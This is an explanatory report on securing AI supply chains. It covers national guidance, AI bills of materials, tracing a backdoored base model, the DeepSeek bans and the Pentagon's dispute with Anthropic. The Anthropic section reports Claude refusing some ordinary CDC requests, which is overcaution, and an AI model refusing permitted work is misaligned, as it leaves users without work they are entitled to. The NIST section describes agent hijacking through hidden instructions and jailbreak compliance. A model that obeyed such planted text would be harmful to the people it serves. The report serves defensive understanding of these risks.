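The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* on 15 October 2024, before Britain published its advice. The two documents are for system owners and are not law. The guidelines set out principles for each stage of a system's life, and the companion guide contains practical measures that the agency compiled with AI and cybersecurity practitioners. The agency calls the companion guide "not prescriptive" and plans to keep updating both documents.

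System owners should protect training data, models and software libraries from manipulation, and ensure that all components meet strict security standards, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A downloaded model therefore needs the same care as a downloaded library. The agency classes supply chain attacks as a "classical" cybersecurity risk, as opposed to new risks such as attacks on the way models learn. This classification suits a malicious version of LiteLLM but fits a poisoned base model less well, because poisoning attacks the way a model learns and also reaches the user through a supplier.

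For Helpwell, the main difference from the British approach would be what a customer could demand. A contract can require provision 5.2.3-3 of EN 304 223, and an auditor can check whether Helpwell repeated its evaluations. A companion guide that lists optional measures is harder to use in this way, but it is easier to update when attackers change their methods, and a small firm can adopt only the measures it needs.

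Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed the joint guide of March 2026, but it does not bind companies in any of the three countries.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are binding. They took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop models only for internal use. Under Article 7, providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, so a firm that builds on someone else's model has a duty to use one from a lawful source, even if the firm did none of the original training.

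China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out more detailed expectations in a technical document in early 2024. Providers that built their services on another company's foundation model were to use one filed with the authorities. Providers were also to record where their training data came from and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. The document was not a law, but providers used it to prepare the security assessments they needed for approval. A recommended national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

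The 5% test is mainly a test for forbidden content, which shows how Chinese regulators' aims differ from those of the British and Singaporean agencies. It would do little against an attack as small as the one Souly and colleagues demonstrated. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document first issued in September 2024, takes a broader view of the supply chain, close to the wide definition that Brackett describes. It counts foreign export restrictions among the risks because they can cut off chips and software.

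### Where the documents agree and differ

All of these documents give responsibility to the organisation that deploys a model, so Helpwell could not tell a British, Singaporean or Chinese customer that a fault in the base model was solely someone else's responsibility. The British and Singaporean texts also put data and models in the same security process as software libraries.

These documents differ most in legal force. Singapore's guidelines and the British Code are voluntary, and ETSI's EN 304 223 binds only companies that accept it in a contract. China's Interim Measures bind every company that offers a covered service.

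The other large difference is in which outside models a firm may use. The British Code and EN 304 223 allow any model if the firm can explain the choice and manage the risk. Under TC260's 2024 document, the model mainly had to be on file with the authorities. A well-documented foreign model that nobody had filed would therefore have been unacceptable under the Chinese document, though the British Code and EN 304 223 would have allowed it. A filed model with secret training data could have met the Chinese requirement, but a firm following the British Code would have to justify in writing why it used the model.

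## Bills of materials for AI systems

EN 304 223 requires firms to keep an inventory of their AI assets but doesn't specify which details to record about each one. Since 2025, government agencies have tried to agree on a list of these details, starting from the existing software bill of materials (SBOM).

### Why a list of libraries is not enough

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the first official minimum elements for an SBOM in July 2021, as Executive Order 14028 required. Five of the seven data fields described each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, and the other two recorded who had written the SBOM and when. Suppliers had to list only top-level dependencies, because the tools of the time could do little more.

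These fields work well for a software library but provide much less information about a model. A model's behavior depends on its training data and on any earlier model that its developer adapted, and the 2021 list had no field for either. It also lacked a field for a hash, so a buyer could not use the SBOM to check that its model file was the one described. Helpwell could have met the 2021 standard by listing a hundred libraries and including a single line for the model.

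CISA staff wrote in August 2023 that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should cover AI models and the data they depend on (Friedman and Leiserson, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). Governments started listing what an SBOM for AI should contain almost two years later. Friedman led CISA's SBOM work from 2021 to 2025.

### The first lists for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a short paper on software bills of materials for AI in June 2025. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) led the work with Italy's cybersecurity agency. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the paper as a concept for improving security through transparency. The paper named broad groups of information, called clusters, and left the individual fields for later. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on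 G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting*, the chairs call it a "Food for Thought" paper and mention the need to avoid duplicating similar projects elsewhere.

The Indian government's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, published a more specific list on 9 July 2025. Its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025) sets out 19 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. They include the model's name, version, developer and licence; the datasets; the software and hardware the model needs; its intended and unsuitable uses; and its known vulnerabilities. Another element, environmental impact, has no bearing on tampering.

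The Indian list has a field for a digital signature on "the model or AIBOM" but none for a hash, so a supplier that signed only the bill of materials would leave the model file unprotected. Lineage, the record of which earlier models a model came from, appears only among the best practices. CERT-In writes that AI products supplied to government bodies "must" come with a bill of materials. However, the law firm AZB & Partners notes in *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) that the guidelines are not legally binding, so an Indian ministry would have to put the requirement in its contracts.

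### What the G7 list contains

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its full list of 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, on 12 May 2026. None of the elements is mandatory. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the list will probably change as AI develops.

| Cluster | Elements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
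| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: its author, date, format, tool and signature, and how components relate |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole product: its parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, contents and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of hardware |
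| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

Five fields in the models cluster identify the model: name, identifier, version, timestamp and producer. The identifier is meant to be read by software, and a common type is the package URL. For a model on Hugging Face, this contains the account name, the model's name and, if the author adds it, the exact revision. It can therefore distinguish the developer's release from a copy uploaded by someone else. The producer field can name several companies, such as one that trained the original model and another that fine-tuned it.

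The description field covers the model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage. Lineage includes any model that the developer fine-tuned or whose outputs the developer used for training. Descriptions are usually free text, which makes lineage harder to search, and lineage is what a firm most needs to search after a compromise. The metadata cluster has a relationship field that suits lineage better, where an author can record that one component is "largely derived from" another, though a careful author would fill in both fields.

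One field holds the hash and another holds the method used to calculate it. The hash can cover the weights, the whole model file or related files, and recording a hash for every file in the release is safest.

Two more fields describe the model's technical design, such as its architecture and number of weights, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The training properties field covers the methods used at each stage, for example learning from human ratings, and will often just link to a model card. The licence field gives the terms of use and can indicate whether the weights, architecture, data and training process are open. The last field links to research papers and other documentation.

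The datasets cluster covers all data used during a model's life, including data used only for testing. It has fields for each dataset's name, identifier, hash and licence, and for whether the data includes personal or otherwise sensitive information. The provenance field is the most demanding because it covers the original sources, how the data was collected, and each step of cleaning and labelling, including the work of Helpwell's contractor.

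The security cluster has fields for the protections in use, any certifications, a link to the producer's security contact and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities. The working group also considered a field for how independently a system can act, but left it out because countries may handle the subject differently. It acknowledged that this information could help in judging the damage from a compromise. The omission is a significant gap for AI agents, because the harm depends heavily on what the agent has permission to do.

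### The general list of July 2026

An AI product is also software, so the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group intends its list to supplement an ordinary SBOM. On 29 July 2026, CISA and agencies from 13 other countries replaced the 2021 minimum elements for an SBOM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields instead of seven. The ten new fields include each component's hash and licence, the tool that generated the SBOM, and the SBOM author's digital signature.

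All 17 fields have counterparts in the G7 list, ten in the metadata cluster and seven in the models cluster. A supplier that already makes a good SBOM has therefore already done part of the work for the AI version.

CISA also no longer limits SBOMs to top-level dependencies. An SBOM should now list every component, including dependencies of dependencies, which is more than the Cyber Resilience Act requires. CISA writes that if an SBOM doesn't list a component with a new vulnerability, customers should be able to conclude that the vulnerability doesn't affect them.

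Authors must also explain empty fields. They should state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it. Customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential details. The 2021 version did not distinguish between the two cases, and organisations complained that this was ambiguous.

The general list still fits models badly. It lets authors leave out files that aren't code, which a supplier could read as permission to omit the weights. It also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. Once Helpwell has saved its fine-tuned model as a complete set of weights, that model runs without the base model, which would therefore not count as a dependency. CISA added no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 list, which covers both points.

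Developers of hosted products may change them many times a day, and CISA warns that producing an SBOM for every change could overwhelm suppliers and customers. The agency suggests letting customers fetch the current SBOM automatically.

The G7 and CISA documents are voluntary. However, the law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the US Food and Drug Administration an SBOM since March 2023. Manufacturers preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act can find technical requirements for SBOMs in BSI's guideline TR-03183-2.

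### A record for Helpwell's assistant

Suppose Helpwell's base model is Tarn-8B, made by Tarn Labs, which is also fictional. The table lists the main entries Helpwell would write, and the last column shows who has the information.

| Part | Element | Entry | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Name and version | Helpwell Support 2.3 | Helpwell |
| Fine-tuned model | Producers | Tarn Labs (original training), Helpwell (fine-tuning) | Helpwell |
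| Fine-tuned model | Hash | SHA-256 hash of each file | Helpwell |
| Fine-tuned model | Lineage | Largely derived from Tarn-8B, version 1.1 | Helpwell |
| Fine-tuning data | Provenance | 50,000 support conversations from shops, cleaned and labelled by a named contractor | Helpwell |
| Fine-tuning data | Sensitivity | Contains customers' personal details | Helpwell |
| Base model | Identifier | Package URL with the account, model name and revision | Helpwell |
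| Base model | Hash | SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file | Helpwell |
| Base model | Licence | Free to use and modify; data and training code not public | Helpwell |
| Base model | Training properties | Link to the model card; details unknown | Tarn Labs |
| Base training data | Names | Main public datasets, from the published summary; the rest unknown | Tarn Labs |
| Base training data | Hashes | Unknown | Tarn Labs, if it kept them |
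| Base training data | Authors of the web pages | Unknown | Probably nobody |
| Software | Components | LiteLLM and every other library, with versions and hashes | Helpwell |
| Hardware | List of parts | Unknown | Cloud provider |

Helpwell can complete nearly everything about its own work in an afternoon. The gaps are almost all in the base model's training data.

CISA's rule concerns what the author of the SBOM knows, so Helpwell has to write "unknown" both for facts that Tarn Labs keeps secret and for facts that nobody recorded. A customer could press Tarn Labs for the hashes of its datasets, but that wouldn't reveal who wrote an anonymous web page. Helpwell should therefore mark each gap as either secret or unrecorded. Friedman and Leiserson also want suppliers to document missing information explicitly, partly because a visible gap may encourage developers to disclose more.

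### Tracing a poisoned base model

Suppose Tarn Labs announces that version 1.1 of its model contains a backdoor and publishes the hashes of the affected files. Helpwell searches its records and finds a match under the base model. It then uses the lineage entries to find every product built on that model, including the support assistant and the recruitment product.

The search would fail without lineage records. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so the files on Helpwell's servers have different hashes from the ones Tarn Labs published. Compressed copies also have different hashes. A company that kept only the hash of its finished model could run the poisoned model for months after the warning.

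Helpwell then has to tell its customers. A common method is a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, a machine-readable statement of whether a flaw affects a product. CERT-In lists four possible answers: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. Helpwell would first report that it was investigating. If its tests showed that the backdoor had survived fine-tuning, it would change the answer to "affected" and advise the shops to have staff approve each reply. After switching to another base model, it would report the new version as fixed and issue a new SBOM. Its federal customer could automatically match the VEX document to the SBOM it already held.

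The record is less useful if the warning concerns a dataset. Even if Tarn Labs' public summary doesn't name the dataset, Helpwell can't rule out that the model was trained on it, because most of the training data is unknown. CISA's rule that unlisted components are absent works for libraries, but not for an incomplete list of training data.

Bills of materials can also help diagnose problems that nobody has announced. The law firm Foley describes a production-line inspection tool that starts missing defects after its vendor updates the model. The cause could be an attack, a flawed library, or an ordinary decline in performance as factory conditions change. The manufacturer could compare the bills of materials from before and after the update to see which components had changed, then test those first.

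### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent models

The two dominant formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX, which comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and SPDX, which comes from the Linux Foundation. Both are open, and CISA advises organisations to accept either.

CycloneDX lists a model alongside the software libraries, as a component of type "machine-learning-model". An attached "modelCard" section can hold the training method, architecture and limitations, and datasets are components of type "data". GitHub's *Minimum Elements* shows a tool developer's first attempt to match these fields to the clusters in the G7's 2025 paper. CycloneDX also has a "pedigree" section for a component's ancestors, where Helpwell would put its base model. A short version of its entry, with the hash and revision cut, could look like this:

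```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "helpwell-support",
  "version": "2.3",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "tarn-8b",
      "version": "1.1",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/tarn-labs/tarn-8b@4e1a..."
    }]
  }
}
```

SPDX added AI fields in 2024, in version 3.0. It describes a model as an "AI package" and a dataset as a "dataset package", and records the links between them as separate statements. For example, an SPDX file might list Tarn-8B as "trained on" a certain dataset and Helpwell's model as a "descendant of" Tarn-8B. This makes chains of models and datasets easy to follow. CycloneDX instead keeps more of the information inside each component's entry.

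Either format could hold everything in Helpwell's table, but according to Friedman and Leiserson, there is no agreement on which fields everyone should fill in. Two suppliers can both send valid CycloneDX files that have little in common beyond the model's name.

### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how completely software can fill in an AI bill of materials from what developers already publish. They started with 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each of these, an OWASP tool read the model's page, produced a CycloneDX file and scored the file's completeness out of 100.

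The average score was 54.3, and no file scored above 68.7. Even these scores make the records look better than they are, because every file received the full 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and version, which the tool fills in itself. The average file earned about 37 of the other 80 points, before small deductions for missing fields.

| Information | Share of the 97,940 files |
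|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A buyer who checked only whether the field was filled in would have accepted almost all of the files.

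Some of the figures are probably low because of the tool. It found no statement of intended use in any of the files, although Hugging Face's model card template has a section on uses and many developers fill it in. Several other fields that were always empty, such as "informationAboutTraining", have SPDX names, while the tool writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that developers leave this information out, and a person reading the same pages would find more of it.

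The score is also a poor measure of security. The fields that Erfan and colleagues counted do not include a hash or the name of the base model. Many of the 269 top-scoring files described compressed copies of well-known models. Liu and Tsai found that publishers of such copies had not recorded enough information for a dependable check.

Older studies also found large gaps in documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that, in July 2022, only 21,902 of Hugging Face's 55,280 models (40%) and 1,925 of its 6,758 datasets (28%) had a documentation page with anything on it.

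Popular projects tend to be better documented. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 7,433 dataset cards then on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had every section that the site suggests filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a similar finding that the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher for documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. Popularity may lead to better documentation or result from it, but either way, a firm that chooses a widely used model will probably have fewer gaps in its documentation to explain.

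### Fields that are hard to fill in

Friedman welcomed the G7 list but told Infosecurity Magazine that many of the list's clusters are "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). For security controls, for example, one supplier might write "encryption and access controls" and another might send 40 pages, and both would have completed the field.

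He also objects to the title, saying in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* that the document lists potentially useful data and that "these aren't the minimum elements". The 2021 list set a minimum, but the G7 document doesn't, so a record with five of its 50 elements follows it as well as one with 45. If Helpwell's federal customer asked only for "an SBOM for AI that follows the G7 guidance", it would have no clear grounds for rejecting a nearly empty SBOM.

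Others were more positive. Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the security company Cybeats, told CyberScoop that the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and finally provides a baseline. Daniel Bardenstein, who runs Manifest Cyber, called it a strong step but questioned how easily organisations could apply it. Both have built tools that generate these records, so they have a commercial interest in wide adoption as well as practical experience.

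Friedman's criticism is stronger for anyone writing a contract. A buyer can solve the problem by naming the fields it requires. Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with 21 fields, nine for models and twelve for datasets. Their list leaves out performance figures and descriptions of security controls. They propose that US lawmakers give an official 540 days to settle a minimum list with industry and researchers, then 180 days to make agencies require it when they buy AI. They warn against imposing a list before there is agreement, because suppliers would have to prepare a different record for each customer.

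Even their shorter list includes four dataset fields that they consider too difficult to standardise at present: original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history. These are also among the fields that would reveal most about possible poisoning.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers have reasons to leave fields blank even when they know the answers. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. The US Commerce Department gave way to similar concerns in its rules on connected cars from China and Russia. It had planned to make importers and carmakers file a bill of materials, but after they commented that the information was sensitive, it let them keep records and produce them on request instead, Morgan Lewis reports.

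The concern about disclosure is reasonable for some fields. A full account of how a company filtered and mixed its training data could save a competitor months of experiments, and a list of security controls could help an attacker. The concern is less convincing for dataset hashes. The hash of a private dataset reveals nothing about its contents. Anyone can calculate the hash of a public dataset and so confirm that the developer used it, but the EU AI Act already requires developers to name their main public datasets.

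Contracts can also provide for partial disclosure. Foley suggests leaving the details with a third party who releases them only in agreed circumstances, having an outside reviewer inspect them, or giving fuller information to customers who accept stricter confidentiality. These options are better suited to a bank that pays a large developer for a model than to a firm like Helpwell, which uses a free one.

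### Late records and live systems

A supplier willing to disclose everything may lack the records to do so. Nigel Douglas of Cloudsmith, a company that sells software supply chain tools, told SecurityWeek that documentation written afterwards "doesn't reconstruct origin". If nobody hashed a dataset before training, a hash calculated a year later reflects only what the dataset contains at that point. Suppliers can avoid this by creating the record during training. Erfan and colleagues mention a research tool, AIBoMGen, that generates and signs such a record, including hashes and details of the datasets and computing environment. It can't help with models that are already trained.

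A bill of materials also describes a system's parts at one moment, while an AI product can take in new material with every question. Raidman considers this the G7 list's main weakness. The bill could name an outside server the product uses, but not the text the server sent at a particular time. Friedman and Leiserson accept this limit and leave such risks to monitoring.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" by itself and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a list to stop an attack, but it makes Friedman's objection more important, because a scanner can do very little with a paragraph about security controls. It can, however, compare a hash or identifier with a list of compromised models in seconds and follow a lineage entry to the next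 model. Helpwell should therefore complete the identifiers, hashes and lineage first and the uptime figures last.

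## Excluding AI suppliers from government systems

A good SBOM for AI names the company that trained a product's base model. Some governments can bar agencies from using a product because of that company alone. The exclusion applies even if the model has a matching hash, a valid signature or a good test score, because the government objects to the company rather than the file.

### Bans on DeepSeek

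DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. People could use it through DeepSeek's website and phone app or download the weights for free. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025 because of concerns about user data collection and possible leaks. Taiwan and Australia also barred DeepSeek from government devices. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* lists the US Commerce Department, the US Navy, New York, Tennessee and Virginia among those that imposed limits before the general federal ban.

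On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they already had. Private companies and individuals may still use them. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither order gives reasons.

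ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* reports that agencies had 60 days from the date DHS issued the order to request an exception from CISA, for example to protect an essential function. That period ended on 22 September, but DHS did not publish the order until 20 October. A vendor that learned of the order from the published notice was therefore too late to ask its customer to request an exception.

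Contractors whose civilian contracts include the standard clause on such orders must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek products under those contracts. If they find any, they must report them within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

### Whether a ban covers downloaded weights

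Questions typed into DeepSeek's app go to the company's servers in China, but an agency can avoid sending DeepSeek any data by running the downloaded weights on its own computers with no outside connection. The Czech cybersecurity agency made this distinction in July 2025, when it warned against DeepSeek's app, website and programming interface but exempted open models that an organisation runs itself without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

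DHS went further by also ordering the removal of "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That would include an American company's product built on DeepSeek's weights, even if it ran entirely in the United States.

Most of the reasons in the order apply only to the hosted service. DHS points to DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal details it collects when users open accounts, and the Chinese government's broad legal access to company infrastructure. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. But as IBTimes UK describes it, the research DHS cites for this warning found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are not evidence of a problem with the models' weights.

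The phrase "developed using" is also unclear. It clearly covers a product that contains a DeepSeek model or a fine-tuned version of one. It might also cover another company's model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code. If Tarn Labs had trained Tarn-8B partly on DeepSeek's answers, Helpwell's federal customer might have to remove the support assistant. Helpwell could not check whether Tarn Labs had done so, because Tarn Labs keeps its training data private.

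### NIST's tests of DeepSeek models

NIST's AI centre provided better evidence about the models in September 2025, when it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One test measured agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it from its task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. In another test, the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

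These weaknesses would remain if an agency ran the weights offline, although a hijacked agent could do less damage without an internet connection. They are a good reason not to use R1-0528 for an agent that handles passwords. However, they don't show that DeepSeek or the Chinese government tampered with the model, since poor safety training could produce the same results. DeepSeek has since released newer models, which an agency would need to test separately. NIST's results therefore support testing every model at least as much as they support banning one supplier.

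### The American legal powers

Before 2025, US law already gave the government several ways to exclude a technology supplier. Congress passed the oldest of the powers described below in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could compromise military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) added two more. Section 4713 lets an agency head act for a single agency, while section 1323 allows orders that cover many agencies at once, as the DeepSeek order does.

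| Power | Legal test | Who decides | What the supplier can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The Secretary of Defense, for the Pentagon's national security systems | No advance notice under the statute; a lawsuit in a district court, unless the Pentagon restricts disclosure of its action |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product | The head of an agency, for that agency | Notice and a chance to reply, which can come afterwards in urgent cases; a petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
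| 41 U.S.C. 1323 | The same definition of risk as section 4713 | DHS, the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence, on the recommendation of an interagency council | A written reply to the recommendation; a petition to the same court within 60 days |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, section 1532 | DeepSeek, High-Flyer or a company High-Flyer backs made the AI | Congress, which named the companies | No special procedure; the company would have to challenge the law itself |

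Sections 3252 and 4713 both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The ban in the 2026 authorisation act would be difficult to challenge in court. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, argued that a similar ban in an earlier defence act was an unconstitutional punishment, and it lost in 2018. Section 1513 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning and tampering, and to put them in its contracts. A supplier can meet those requirements by changing its practices, but doing so would not exempt DeepSeek from the ban.

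In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for many agencies, invited comments on a draft clause that would have limited contractors to "American AI systems". The clause would have excluded European and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency has added provisions requiring contractors and subcontractors to protect government data that AI models process, a requirement that applies to every supplier.

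### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also used these powers against an American company, Anthropic, whose Claude models US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The Pentagon's legal name is still the Department of Defense, but the Trump administration has called it the Department of War since 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history of the dispute.

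Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for how AI could change surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

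On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal decisions, under section 3252 and section 4713, followed on 3 March.

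Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" and could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deploys it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government later stopped relying on the claim about deployed models and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update.

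The government also cited two incidents. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

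### Opposite rulings under two statutes

Anthropic had to bring two cases because disputes under the statutes go to different courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. The court read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. It also found that the Pentagon had never explained why milder measures would not work, and had relied on a risk assessment from the wrong official.

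The court concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It cited an email that Michael sent the day after the designation, which said of a new contract that "we are very close here". The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The court wrote that the Pentagon remains free to choose another AI vendor.

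The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under section 4713 on 25 September, ruling two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had already stopped some government tasks, and because the dispute over the military operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority also found that Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy.

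The main legal question was what "manipulate" means. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design and operation, whatever the developer's motive. The majority accepted that section 3252 requires hostile intent and that the California court could reasonably find none. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list.

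The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude system by system. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out of subcontractors' work. The court answered that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum, and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with barred companies.

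On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

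The section 3252 designation has no effect for now, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the section 4713 designation as fully in force. That designation applies to Pentagon work and does not require Helpwell's civilian customer to avoid Claude. If Helpwell won a Pentagon contract, it would have to keep Claude out of the product and the work done under the contract. The article says it is unclear whether this requirement also covers office software, such as an accounting tool with Claude built in.

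### How wide "supply chain risk" has become

Under the majority's reading, the definition could fit almost any commercial AI model, since the major developers all train their models to refuse some requests. It could also fit much ordinary software. National Law Review cites a vendor that can cut off customers who don't pay and a developer that can send out updates. A wide definition doesn't mean every supplier can be excluded, because an agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure will do. But courts defer heavily to such findings. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether the decision was reasonable, and that it resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

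A practical argument for the wide reading is that if a model refuses to work during an attack, the consequences are the same whether or not its developer meant harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a vendor's power to withhold or change critical technology can be a risk even without any intent to sabotage.

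Critics worry about how the government could use this much discretion. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They added that developers might stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon could designate companies over safeguards it dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's wording pointed to a narrower set of threats.

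The ruling also makes the term "supply chain risk" less informative. Most of the guidance is about components that someone has tampered with or misdescribed. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its restrictions, and the government pointed to no actual tampering, so no hash, signature or bill of materials could have settled the dispute. DHS relied on the same statutory definition when it acted against DeepSeek over possible access by a foreign government. A company that sees a supplier described this way therefore needs to read the reasons before concluding that the supplier's files are unsafe, but the Pentagon's order on DeepSeek doesn't give any.

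### The EU's proposed restrictions

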